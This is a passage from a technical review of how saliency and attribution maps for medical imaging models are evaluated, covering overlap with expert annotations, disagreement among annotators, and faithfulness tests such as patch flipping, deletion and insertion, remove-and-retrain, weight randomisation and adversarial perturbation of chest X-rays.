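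$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap E|}{|H\cup E|}$$

Suppose a map highlights 400 pixels and fully covers a lesion of 100 pixels. The shared area is 100 pixels and the total area is 400, so the IoU is 0.25. A map that highlights 100 pixels and covers 40 pixels of the lesion also scores 40/160 = 0.25, even though the first map is too broad and the second misses most of the lesion. To distinguish them, a study could also report the share of the lesion that the map covers (100% and 40%) and the share of the highlighted area that lies on the lesion (25% and 40%).

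The hit rate, also called the pointing game, uses only the map's highest-scoring pixel. An image counts as a hit if that pixel lies inside the expert's region. A third measure is the share of attribution inside the region, which adds up the scores *R<sub>p</sub>* of the pixels there and divides by the total for the image:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_{p\in E}R_p}{\sum_{p}R_p}$$

IoU needs a cut-off, and the other two measures do not. In the 400-pixel map, suppose that 240 pixels score 0.3, 110 score 0.6, 40 score 0.8 and 10 score 1.0, with the higher scores falling mostly on the lesion:

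| Lowest score that counts as highlighted | Pixels highlighted | Of these, on the lesion | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 400 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 160 | 90 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 45 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |

The IoU ranges from 0.10 to 0.53 for the same map and the same drawing. Across that range, the map still counts as a hit, and the share of attribution inside the lesion stays at 0.38.

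Researchers choose this cut-off in different ways. *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* (Pe, Famiglini and colleagues, 2024) highlights pixels that score more than one standard deviation above the map's average. *Evaluation and Comparison of CNN Visual Explanations for Histopathology* (Graziani, Lompech and colleagues) sets the cut-off so that maps highlight 60% of the pixels on average. If a map highlights 60% of an image and the expert's region covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.083, even when the map covers the whole region. Comparing IoU values between studies is therefore risky.

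The hit rate also depends on the size of the region. A pixel chosen at random has a 20% chance of falling inside a region that covers 20% of the image, but only a 1% chance if the region covers 1%. An enlarged heart is therefore much easier to hit than a small nodule, and a hit rate means little unless it is compared with the rate expected by chance.

On tissue slides, researchers also have to decide which areas to count. *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* scales attention weights to each slide's minimum and maximum, applies a cut-off and turns the remaining patches into rectangles, which it compares with drawn outlines. The score covers only pieces of tissue that contain both an annotation and highlighted patches. Highlights on a piece without any annotation therefore do not lower the score, although a pathologist would probably regard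 them as false alarms.

### X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs

Saporta and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for these comparisons by including a human benchmark. They tested seven explanation methods on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists outlined the findings to provide the reference regions, and three others outlined them independently, which let the researchers compare the maps' scores with those of experts doing a similar task. All five radiologists knew which findings were present, so the benchmark measures how well they located a finding, not how well they diagnosed it.

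Grad-CAM on the DenseNet-121 network generally performed best, but its average IoU was about a quarter below that of the three radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% below theirs. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the IoU was 76% lower and the hit rate 66% lower. Maps did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregularly shaped. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presented the results as evidence that heatmaps need further refinement before clinical use.

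Later researchers have reused the same drawings. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) uses them to test whether language models that accept images can locate nine of the findings. The gap between maps and radiologists has not closed. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Grad-CAM's highest point hit the reference region for 58% of findings with one model and 38% with another, compared with 89% for radiologists.

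Hit rates were also low for mammograms. Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, trained a network to detect breast cancer and tested it on 748 women, half of whom had cancer. Three breast radiologists had together drawn boxes around the proven cancers, using the pathology reports. The hit rate was 0.41 for Grad-CAM, 0.30 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.35 for Eigen-CAM, which displays the dominant pattern in the network's last feature maps. The differences between methods were not statistically significant.

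For these scores, the researchers also counted near misses within a margin of 15 around the box. If the margin is 15 pixels in the 512 × 512 image, it almost triples the target area for a box 40 pixels wide.

The hit rates barely changed when Cerekci and colleagues counted only cancers that the model had detected. Grad-CAM stayed at 0.41, and the other two methods rose by 0.01 each. The model missed 31% of the cancers, so Grad-CAM's hit rate on the missed ones must also have been about 0.4. A radiologist who saw a Grad-CAM map peak on a tumour would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the model had detected it.

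The network's design may partly explain the low scores in this study. The network received two views of each breast, one from above and one from the side, as two channels of a single image. Such a network mixes its channels in the first layer, so Grad-CAM produces one grid for both views, even though a tumour usually appears at a different position in each. The scores are therefore weak evidence about how well Grad-CAM would work on a network that processes each view separately.

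A newer type of model has not solved the problem in retinal photographs. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026) adapted large pretrained image models to detect eye damage from diabetes. They compared one model's maps with lesions that experts had outlined in 49 images, all of which the model had classified correctly. They made the maps with Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell of a feature map by its own gradient instead of the map's average gradient.

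| Lesion | Images | Grad-CAM IoU | Grad-CAM hit rate | HiResCAM IoU | HiResCAM hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) | 49 | 0.013 | 0% | 0.009 | 2% |
| Haemorrhages | 49 | 0.041 | 8% | 0.036 | 10% |
| Hard exudates (fatty deposits) | 49 | 0.026 | 2% | 0.045 | 2% |
| Soft exudates (pale, swollen patches) | 26 | 0.012 | 4% | 0.020 | 4% |
| Any of these | 49 | 0.068 | 12% | 0.070 | 16% |

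The overall hit rates correspond to six and eight images, so they are not grounds for preferring either method. The low IoU for microaneurysms was almost inevitable because the maps started as a 16 × 16 grid, in which each square covers 14 × 14 pixels of the image. If a microaneurysm covers four pixels and the map highlights only the square containing it, the IoU is 4/196, or 0.02. Low resolution explains the bottom row less well, since the highest point on the map missed every marked lesion in more than 80% of those images.

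### Scoring cells instead of areas

An outline around a tumour encloses blood vessels, immune cells and connective tissue as well as cancer cells. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by scoring individual cells. They trained separate networks to recognise melanoma, breast cancer and lung cancer in small patches of tissue, and made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. A pathologist labelled 8,486 cells in 15 larger tiles, leaving out any too ambiguous to identify.

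The researchers gave each cell the average positive score within a small circle around its centre. They used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well these scores separated cancer cells from everything else the pathologist had labelled. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer cell scores higher than a randomly chosen structure of another kind. Random maps score 0.5, and the real maps scored clearly higher for all three cancers.

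The melanoma maps were the least accurate on weakly scored cells. Hägele and colleagues traced this to two of the five tiles, in which lymphocytes (immune cells) had invaded the tumour and received small positive scores. Without those tiles, the area under the curve was 0.94. The network's good results on whole patches had not revealed this weakness. The researchers warn that a network may learn to associate lymphocytes with cancer if the two usually occur together in the training data.

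The method assumes that a good model uses every cancer cell. But a network could classify a patch correctly from a few conspicuous cells, and a faithful map would then leave the others blank and score lower. The score also ignores the tissue between labelled cells, so a map could highlight large areas of it without scoring lower.

Hägele and colleagues also used maps to expose three faults in training data:

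| Fault | What the maps highlighted |
|---|---|
| The label of each patch depended only on the cell at its centre | The centre, wherever else cancer cells lay |
| Every cancer patch had a 5 × 5 pixel coloured square in one corner | The square, while the model scored 100% on the test |
| The training data contained no necrosis (dead tissue) | Large areas of necrosis, as if they were cancer |

The researchers added the square themselves and already knew about the other two faults, so they knew what to look for. Still, these are good examples of what a detailed map can reveal, since the first two faults were visible in a single image and wouldn't have lowered accuracy on test data with the same fault.

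Scoring how much each map overlaps with a region drawn by an expert would not have caught all three problems. The score would have been very low for the coloured square, but it could have been excellent despite the centre bias, because the cell that determined the label was also the cell at the centre. The necrosis problem would have affected the score only if the test images contained necrosis, which is a reason to choose test images for variety as well as for clear disease.

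### Seven radiologists and five muscle scans

Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, collected both drawings and opinions for the same maps. They trained a model on 1,371 magnetic resonance images to distinguish healthy muscle from muscle affected by distal myopathy, a group of genetic muscle diseases, and it classified about 95% correctly. The model combines a network that processes the whole image with one that examines small areas, and the maps are made from the two networks' combined features.

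A senior radiologist had outlined the abnormal muscle in only five images. Seven other radiologists, mostly residents and clinical researchers with one to nine years of experience, drew their own regions on the same images. They then commented on the maps, rated them and said how much they trusted the model.

The paper reports two scores. One is the share of attribution inside the region. For the other, which can be called the top-pixel score, software counts the pixels in the region, selects the same number of highest-scoring pixels from the map, and calculates what share of them falls inside the region. The researchers used both scores for three different comparisons, which are easy to confuse. These are averages over the five images:

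| What is compared | Share inside the region | Top-pixel score |
|---|---|---|
| Maps with the senior radiologist's regions | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Maps with each of the seven radiologists' regions | 0.03 to 0.41 | 0.13 to 0.48 |
| Each of the seven radiologists' regions with the senior radiologist's | 0.48 to 0.97 | 0.13 to 0.55 |

The first two rows evaluate the maps, and the third measures agreement between people as a human benchmark. On the first score, all seven radiologists matched their senior colleague more closely than the maps did. On the top-pixel score, the maps did better than five of the seven. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues take this to mean that the model highlights the single most important pixel better than most of the radiologists.

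That conclusion doesn't follow, because the top-pixel score works differently for maps and drawings. A map ranks every pixel, so its top 100 can always be compared with a reference region of 100 pixels, whereas a drawing only marks pixels as inside or outside. If a radiologist marks 26 pixels and 25 of them lie within that reference region, the first score is 0.96, but the top-pixel score is only about 0.25 because the other 75 reference pixels are unmarked. One of the seven radiologists had almost exactly this profile, with average scores of 0.97 and 0.25. The maps probably scored higher than five radiologists because those radiologists drew smaller regions than their senior colleague, not because they looked in the wrong place.

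Region size also affects the comparison between maps and radiologists. The radiologist whose regions contained the most attribution (0.41) also had the lowest share of drawn area inside the senior radiologist's regions (0.48). Drawing large regions would explain both figures.

The scores for individual images show how much depends on who drew the region:

| Image | Share of attribution in the senior radiologist's region | Lowest and highest among the seven | Favourable comments | Criticisms |
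|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.25 | "Fairly useful" | Highlights only edges |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.26 | "Quite meaningful" | Too broad |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.00 to 0.58 | "Fairly useful" | Favours one side, incomplete |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 | Highlights the whole region of interest | Extends too far, unspecific |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.00 to 0.84 | Separates healthy from diseased muscle | Irrelevant highlights, incomplete |

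On image 5, one radiologist's region contained 84% of the attribution and another's contained none, so a study with a single annotator could have reported either figure.

Overall, the radiologists' opinions matched the measurements. Most of the attribution lay outside the regions they drew, and they complained that the maps highlighted the wrong places. None of them agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Five distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. As with these five images, the same kind of map scored low on a public set of breast ultrasound images in which every lesion is outlined, at only 0.11 and 0.15.

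For individual images, the agreement is much less clear. Image 5 scored far higher than the rest but drew the same kinds of criticism, and someone found image 1 fairly useful despite its low score. Five images are too few for a meaningful correlation, and the satisfaction ratings apply to the maps as a whole. Some radiologists also praised maps for identifying the healthier part of a muscle, which helped them recognise the diseased part, but any attribution on healthy muscle lowers the score when the reference region contains only abnormal tissue.

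Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also tested whether the maps identified the areas that most affected the model's prediction. They blurred the highest-scoring areas first, then repeated the test starting with the lowest-scoring areas, and compared the effects on the prediction. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average difference for the muscle images was 0.002, so the maps were hardly better than chance at identifying these areas. The maps' poor match with the radiologists' regions is therefore not good evidence that the model relied on the wrong tissue.

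### When experts draw different regions

Scoring a map against an expert's region assumes that another expert would draw roughly the same one. Pe and colleagues tested this with two experienced radiologists and two residents, who marked the fracture in 27 X-rays of the spine. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.025, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The clinicians worked with cropped images of uneven quality and couldn't adjust the brightness or contrast, so they might agree better in normal practice.

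The researchers merged the four drawings with an algorithm that estimates how reliable each annotator is. When annotators barely agree, the merged region may not represent anyone's opinion, even though it looks like any other reference region. The coarser maps reached an average IoU of 6% to 8% against the merged regions. Without the clinicians' own scores against the same regions, nobody can tell how much of the low overlap is due to the maps.

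Agreement among experts also depends on how detailed the question is. In *Deep learning for multiclass tumor cell detection in histopathology slides*, five pathologists independently marked cells of an inherited stomach cancer. Their agreement was measured by F1 score, which is 1 if two people mark exactly the same cells and 0 if they have none in common. It averaged 0.74 for tumour cells of any type, but 0.42 when the type also had to match. For the type they agreed on least, it was 0.23. A map meant to explain a distinction between these types could hardly be validated against one pathologist's labels.

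Many findings have no sharp edge. Inflammation fades into normal tissue, and fluid in the lungs appears on an X-ray as a gradual haze. Small differences at the boundary lower IoU substantially. If two experts draw circles around the same centre, with radii of 10 and 12 pixels, the IoU is 100/144, or 0.69. In Saporta and colleagues' study, the radiologists' average IoU was highest for enlarged hearts, at 0.72. Boundary differences affect the hit rate less, and the radiologists' hit rate exceeded 0.9 for four of the ten findings.

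In other cases, the decisive area is clear but tiny. Graziani, Lompech and colleagues point out that isolated tumour cells can determine a diagnosis while covering less than 0.008% of a slide. They also note that tissue images, unlike photographs, have no central subject, since each contains several kinds of cells and structures.

Consensus drawings hide disagreement, just as consensus reviews do. Cerekci and colleagues deliberately did not measure agreement between their three radiologists, so readers cannot tell how many misses were close to a box that one of them would have drawn larger. Using a single annotator also hides disagreement. *Machine Learning Models Using General and Tissue-Specific Feature Extractors for Accurate Subtyping* relies on one pathologist's outlines of lung tumours on two slides. The pathologist had not seen the model's results, which is a strength, but two slides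 cannot support a general claim. Scoring each map against several experts' separate drawings, and reporting how well the experts score against each other, would be more informative.

### Interpreting a mismatch

A map may not match an expert's region for several reasons. Saporta and colleagues' model was very good at recognising medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but Grad-CAM's highest point lay on the device in only about 36% of cases. The method's grid may have been too coarse for a thin tube. The model may also have relied on heart-monitor leads and stickers, which often accompany tubes but which the radiologists were told not to outline, or on the general appearance of bedside X-rays. The hit rate cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Saporta and colleagues conclude that poor localisation alone cannot show whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

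The regions that are useful for a prediction sometimes lie outside the area an expert would outline. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, a review published in 2026, describes a commercial tool that predicts microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, from slides of bowel cancer. The most predictive regions were often outside the tumour and included inflammation and mucus, so a low overlap with the tumour's outline would not be a reason to reject this tool. But mucus was also associated with false positives, so a medically relevant feature can still lead to wrong predictions.

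A good match is also ambiguous. Graziani, Lompech and colleagues compared maps for breast tissue with the outlines of four types of nuclei. The maps overlapped most with tumour nuclei, which would usually count as evidence that the network had learned to recognise them. But maps from a network with random weights overlapped with tumour nuclei only slightly less, and the difference was not significant. Tumour nuclei were so numerous in these images that almost any map would have overlapped with many of them.

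Pe and colleagues made maps directly from their classifier and also trained separate networks to imitate those maps from the classifier's internal features. The imitations were less accurate copies on new images than on the training images, but they matched the clinicians' regions better than the originals did. The IoU rose from 7.3% to 8.3% for coarse maps and from 3.8% to 7.5% for fine ones. The researchers consider the imitations the most reliable, judged by similarity to the clinicians' opinions. However, the imitations explain the classifier less directly, and they match the clinicians better because they differ from the maps they were trained to copy.

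*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) makes the general point that a map can highlight the right anatomy for the wrong reason. It also reports that, in a widely used set of chest X-ray boxes, one radiologist drew each box after seeing the label. Like the expert's markings of infected grain in the barley study, such boxes may be a poor guide to the pixels a network needs.

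Developers can also train a model to produce maps that match the regions experts draw. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) penalized chest X-ray models during training for highlighting areas outside the radiologists' boxes. They trained 224 models across seven findings, varying the form and strength of the penalty, and typical accuracy changed little. With a stronger penalty, a larger share of the total attribution fell inside the boxes, but fewer boxes contained any highlighted area and the strongest half of each map matched the boxes less well. A researcher could therefore report the same change as an improvement or a deterioration, depending on the measure chosen.

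The boxes were also loose enough to include a lot of normal tissue, and a box counted as covered if the highlighted half of the image included just 1% of it, so a diffuse map could easily pass. The more basic problem is that the overlap score is much weaker evidence once the training process rewards it. The score cannot show whether the penalty taught the model to rely on the disease or only changed where Grad-CAM places its colours while the model continues to use other features.

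## Testing whether a map reflects the model

Researchers can test whether a map reflects the model by changing the image and recomputing the prediction, or by changing the model and recomputing the map. A map can fail either test even if it looks convincing.

### Patch flipping

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues test heatmaps of tissue slides by removing patches in the order of their scores, a procedure they call patch flipping. They rank a slide's patches by score and divide them into 100 equal groups. They remove the highest-scoring group, run the model on the remaining patches, record the prediction, and repeat with the next group until no patches are left. Then they restore the slide and repeat the process starting with the lowest-scoring group. If the map reflects the model, the prediction should fall quickly when the top patches are removed first, and stay high or rise when the bottom patches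 are removed first.

The result is the area between the two curves, which the researchers call the symmetric relevance gain (SRG). If *f<sub>m</sub>* is the model's output after the removal of *m* groups out of *M*, then

$$\mathrm{SRG}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=0}^{M}\left(f_m^{\text{bottom first}}-f_m^{\text{top first}}\right)$$

Suppose a slide has four patches, and the model's output is the average of the evidence in whichever patches it receives. Patches A, B, C and D carry evidence of +6, +3, 0 and −3 for tumour, so the output is 1.5 for the full slide. It is 0 for an empty slide. A correct map ranks the patches A, B, C, D. A faulty map ranks them D, A, B, C. Attention weights could easily produce this mistake because they have no sign.

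| Patches removed | Correct map, top first | Correct map, bottom first | Faulty map, top first | Faulty map, bottom first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −3 | 6 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the correct map, the gaps between the curves are 3, 6 and 9, which gives an SRG of 18/4 = 4.5. For the faulty map, the gaps are −1, 0 and −3, which gives an SRG of −4/4 = −1. Random rankings average zero, so the faulty map scores worse than an average random ranking.

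Patch flipping uses only the order of the scores, so changing the colours or the scaling does not change the result. A map that exaggerates trivial differences does as well as one that shows them accurately. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues suggest that future work should test whether the size of a score matches the patch's actual influence. Blurring can change the order, so a good result for the raw scores may not apply to a blurred overlay.

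### Attention heatmaps and the alternatives

The researchers used patch flipping to compare six ways of scoring patches: attention, squared gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, and the model's prediction for each patch on its own. They also included a random ranking as a control. Their ten datasets covered classification (such as detecting tumour in lymph nodes), regression (such as estimating the extent of a DNA-repair defect in breast cancer), and survival.

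For each dataset, the researchers trained three kinds of model: attention models; transformers, which let the patches exchange information; and Mamba models, which process the patches as a sequence before averaging them. They also used two pretrained networks to turn patches into numbers, which made 60 combinations in all.

The researchers ranked the six methods and the control on every slide from 1 (most faithful) to 7. Across all combinations, the average rank was 1.8 for single-patch prediction, 2.1 for relevance propagation and 2.8 for integrated gradients. Attention and the two simpler gradient methods had average ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. The researchers conclude that attention heatmaps were unfaithful in almost all cases.

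They also compared the methods in pairs, using an effect size *r* from Wilcoxon's signed-rank test. They counted values below 0.2 as negligible, 0.2 to 0.5 as weak to moderate, and anything higher as strong. On average, the three best methods beat the other three and the random ranking with strong effect sizes, while the differences among the best three were moderate at most. Because *r* depends on the signs and size ranks of the slide-by-slide differences, it mainly measures how consistently one method beats another. Its maximum is about 0.87 for a large set of slides. If a method's wins and losses are similar in size, it wins on about 79% of slides when *r* is 0.5 and about 62% when *r* is 0.2.

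Relevance propagation was the best method for transformers, and single-patch prediction was usually the best for attention and Mamba models. On a transformer that predicted survival in kidney cancer, for example, relevance propagation had an average rank of 1.4, against 2.3 for single-patch prediction. On an attention model for the DNA-repair defect, single-patch prediction had the better average rank, 1.5 against 2.1, although the effect size was negligible. In both cases, attention heatmaps were no more faithful than a random ranking on many slides.

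Attention did better when the task was detecting tumour in lymph nodes. With an attention model, its faithfulness did not differ significantly from that of integrated gradients or the simpler gradient methods. This is probably because heavily weighted patches in this task usually contain tumour and so support the prediction, which makes it less of a problem that attention doesn't show whether a patch counts for or against the prediction.

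The benchmark may favour single-patch prediction, because near the end of the bottom-first run the model receives only the few top-ranked patches, which is close to how that method calculates its scores. This overlap cannot explain the poor results for attention, however, since relevance propagation and integrated gradients remove no patches and still did almost as well.

These results also raise doubts about some current advice. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists "highlights decision-driving patches" as a strength of attention. It cautions that the weights capture correlation, not causation, and recommends checking them against regions marked by experts and across scanners and institutions. A heatmap could pass all of these checks and still rank the patches no better than chance.

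### Deletion and insertion

For ordinary images, the equivalent tests work on pixels. As Sadafi and colleagues describe them, deletion sets pixels to zero, starting with the highest-scoring, and insertion starts from an image of zeros and restores pixels in the same order. The software plots the model's output at each stage and calculates the area under the curve. A good map produces a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

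Insertion is closely related to patch flipping. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video models, points out that removing the least relevant regions first leaves the same regions in place as inserting the most relevant ones first, if the ranking and removal method are the same. The SRG is therefore the insertion area minus the deletion area.

Deletion and insertion are useful together because deletion tests whether a region is necessary for the model's prediction, while insertion tests whether it is sufficient. If an image contains two similar patches of tumour and the map ranks both highly, deletion has little effect until both are gone, while insertion restores the probability as soon as the first patch is added back.

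Slides often contain this kind of repetition. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) deleted the top-ranked patches from lung cancer slides and measured the change in the predicted probability of the correct class. For a standard transformer, deleting 256 patches lowered the probability by only 0.001. For the paper's own method of selecting patches, the drop was 0.046. The rankings may still be right despite these small drops, because a large tumour may fill thousands of patches with much the same evidence.

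*ReaMIL* (2026) also notes that the high-attention patches in a heatmap are not guaranteed to be enough to reproduce the prediction, and that the rest of the slide might produce it too. The paper measures the smallest number of patches that is enough for a diagnosis, which would help a pathologist judge whether a few red patches could account for the result.

### Remove and retrain

Like occlusion, deletion may lower the prediction only because the image looks unnatural. The remove-and-retrain test addresses this by deleting the highest-scoring pixels from the images and training a new model on what remains, so that the model can adapt to the blank areas. If its accuracy falls much further than that of a model trained on images with random pixels deleted, the highest-scoring pixels probably contained information that the rest of the image lacked.

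This takes a lot of computation, because every explanation method and every level of removal needs its own trained model. The retrained model also isn't the one the map was meant to explain. If the original model relied on the nucleus and the new one can diagnose the cell equally well from the cytoplasm, accuracy will stay high and a faithful map will seem poor. The opposite error is also possible, because the shape of a blank area can reveal the class. A map that covers a lobed nucleus leaves a lobed hole, which the new model might learn to recognise.

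Sadafi and colleagues applied the remove-and-retrain, insertion and deletion tests to their blood-cell models. One dataset, DeepAPL, covered 106 patients with two kinds of leukaemia. The other, called the AML dataset, contained 81,214 cells from four genetic subtypes and healthy donors. They tested Grad-CAM, relevance propagation and information bottleneck attribution (IBA), which adds noise to the network's internal features and finds the areas that must stay free of noise to preserve the prediction. A variant called InputIBA does this for individual pixels.

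Many of the maps looked sensible. A medical expert had annotated a small number of cells from the AML dataset, and on the first two cells shown in the paper, all four methods highlighted what the expert considered relevant. On the remaining cells, the methods highlighted different areas and agreed with the expert only some of the time. The tests did not identify a single best method either:

| Dataset | Best in remove-and-retrain | Best in insertion and deletion |
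|---|---|---|
| DeepAPL | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| AML | Relevance propagation and IBA | InputIBA and relevance propagation |

Grad-CAM did best on DeepAPL even though some of its maps missed the white blood cell and highlighted the background at the edge of the image. A reviewer who saw those maps might well have rejected the method. On the AML dataset, a laboratory using only insertion and deletion tests would have chosen InputIBA or relevance propagation, while one using only retraining might have chosen IBA.

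Some of these differences may be noise. The DeepAPL test set held about 21 patients, so each patient accounted for almost five percentage points of accuracy in any one run. The original model classified 65% of patients correctly, while always choosing the larger group would be correct for about 68%. Its other scores show that it had learned something, but its accuracy was too modest to leave much room for measuring a further drop.

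### Randomising the model's weights

A network's weights contain everything it learned in training, so replacing them with random numbers should change a map that explains the trained model. If the map hardly changes, it must mostly reflect the image or the network's structure.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020; published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2021). They trained networks to detect pneumothorax and pneumonia, then randomised one network's weights layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step, they compared the new map with the original using a structural similarity measure that is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with nothing in common.

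Even maps of different patients' X-rays have some similarity. The researchers averaged this similarity over 50 random pairs for each method. A method passed if the similarity between its original map and the map from the fully randomised network was below this average.

Arun and colleagues also tested whether the maps located the disease, whether two separately trained copies of a network produced similar maps (repeatability), and whether two different network designs did (reproducibility). For repeatability and reproducibility, the lower of their two pass marks was a similarity of 0.5. In this table, the result for pneumothorax comes before the result for pneumonia:

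| Method | Depends on the weights | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No / yes | No / no | No / no |
| SmoothGrad | No / yes | No / no | No / no |
| Integrated gradients | No / no | No / no | No / no |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | No / yes | No / no | No / no |
| Grad-CAM | Yes / yes | No / yes | No / yes |
| XRAI | No / no | Yes / yes | No / yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes / yes | No / yes | No / no |
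| Guided Grad-CAM | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | No / yes |

XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients and scores whole regions of the image, located both diseases best and gave the most repeatable maps, but it failed the randomisation test on both datasets. Its regions may mostly follow the outlines in the X-ray. That would explain both the repeatability and the failed test, because separately trained networks would then produce similar maps, and so would a network that has learned nothing.

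Comparing the maps with the radiologists' boxes for pneumonia supports the same conclusion. Maps from a randomised network matched the boxes about as well as maps from the trained one for integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and better for SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients. A map can therefore partly overlap with the disease even if the network has learned nothing.

All eight methods failed at least one criterion, but a failure does not always mean the method is flawed. Two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different features, and faithful maps should then differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that explanations need not be the same across models, although they consider some stability desirable.

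Passing the randomisation test also does not show that a map correctly describes what the model learned, since a method that converted the weights into meaningless noise would pass easily. Failing the test can show that a map does not depend on what the model learned. The results for particular methods need care because three of them failed on one dataset and passed on the other. Integrated gradients failed on both, but was among the three most faithful methods on tissue slides. These findings are compatible because the researchers who studied tissue slides applied the method to patches instead of pixels and used a different test.

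### Tiny changes to the image

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) trained two networks to recognise five findings on chest X-rays. They then kept the networks fixed, altered the X-rays by amounts that are hard to see, and tested seven explanation methods.

In one experiment, an algorithm searched for small changes that would reverse the prediction without changing the map. It succeeded almost completely. The networks' average area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, while the maps' average similarity to the originals was 0.76 to 0.88. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) fell from 67.1% to 2%, but the maps highlighted much the same areas.

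In the other experiment, the algorithm preserved the prediction but moved the map towards a square in the top right corner. The networks' performance stayed at 0.88, but the maps' similarity to the originals dropped to between 0.32 and 0.54. Their similarity to the square was 0.65 for Grad-CAM and at least 0.74 for the other methods.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the first kind of attack on a commercial prototype whose workings they could not see. They gave it images altered using their own networks. Its area under the curve fell by 8.6%, while the similarity of its maps stayed above 0.88.

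Two radiologists then looked at 270 pairs of X-rays, each an original and an altered version, and tried to pick the altered one. They judged the X-rays, not the maps. Although they had practised on 150 labelled pairs, one was right on 63 of the 270 (23.3%) and the other on 121 (44.8%). Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the changes are hard for experts to spot.

Guessing would give about 135 correct answers, and rarely fewer than 119 or more than 151. The radiologist who scored 121 could have been guessing, but a score of 63 is far too low for that. The radiologist with that score may have noticed a real difference and consistently taken the altered image for the original, or the researchers may have counted unanswered pairs as wrong. Either way, the scores don't prove that the alterations were invisible.

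The attacks show that a prediction can change without its map changing, and vice versa, but not how often this happens with ordinary X-rays. Zhang and colleagues found that the correlation between changes in the prediction and changes in the map was at most 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second. These values are low partly because the algorithm was searching for images in which only one of the two changed.

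An unchanged map can also be correct. If the altered pixels lie in the same part of the lung, the model may still rely on that part but draw the opposite conclusion from it. The maps that moved to the corner are harder to justify, because a radiologist would see colour in an irrelevant part of an otherwise normal-looking X-ray, even though the prediction had not changed.

### When the protocol affects the result

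The main objection to deletion tests is that the result may depend on what replaces the deleted parts. On a stained slide, a black square might look like pigment or ink, and a white one like a gap in the tissue.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested whether explanation maps reflect the model, using breast MRI scans. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. Their model was a transformer that processed each scan slice by slice. To compare seven explanation methods, they ranked the patches of each scan by importance and deleted them in steps of 5%.

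They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a very dark value, a very bright value or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the patch inside the transformer so that it has no part in the calculation. These are the areas under the deletion curve for four of the methods and a random order, where lower is better:

| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
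|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM both combine the transformer's attention with gradients for the predicted class. With black patches, every method scored within 0.01 of the random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, HiResCAM beat random by 0.095 and the two leading methods beat it by 0.176. A team that used only black patches could have concluded that none of the maps was useful.

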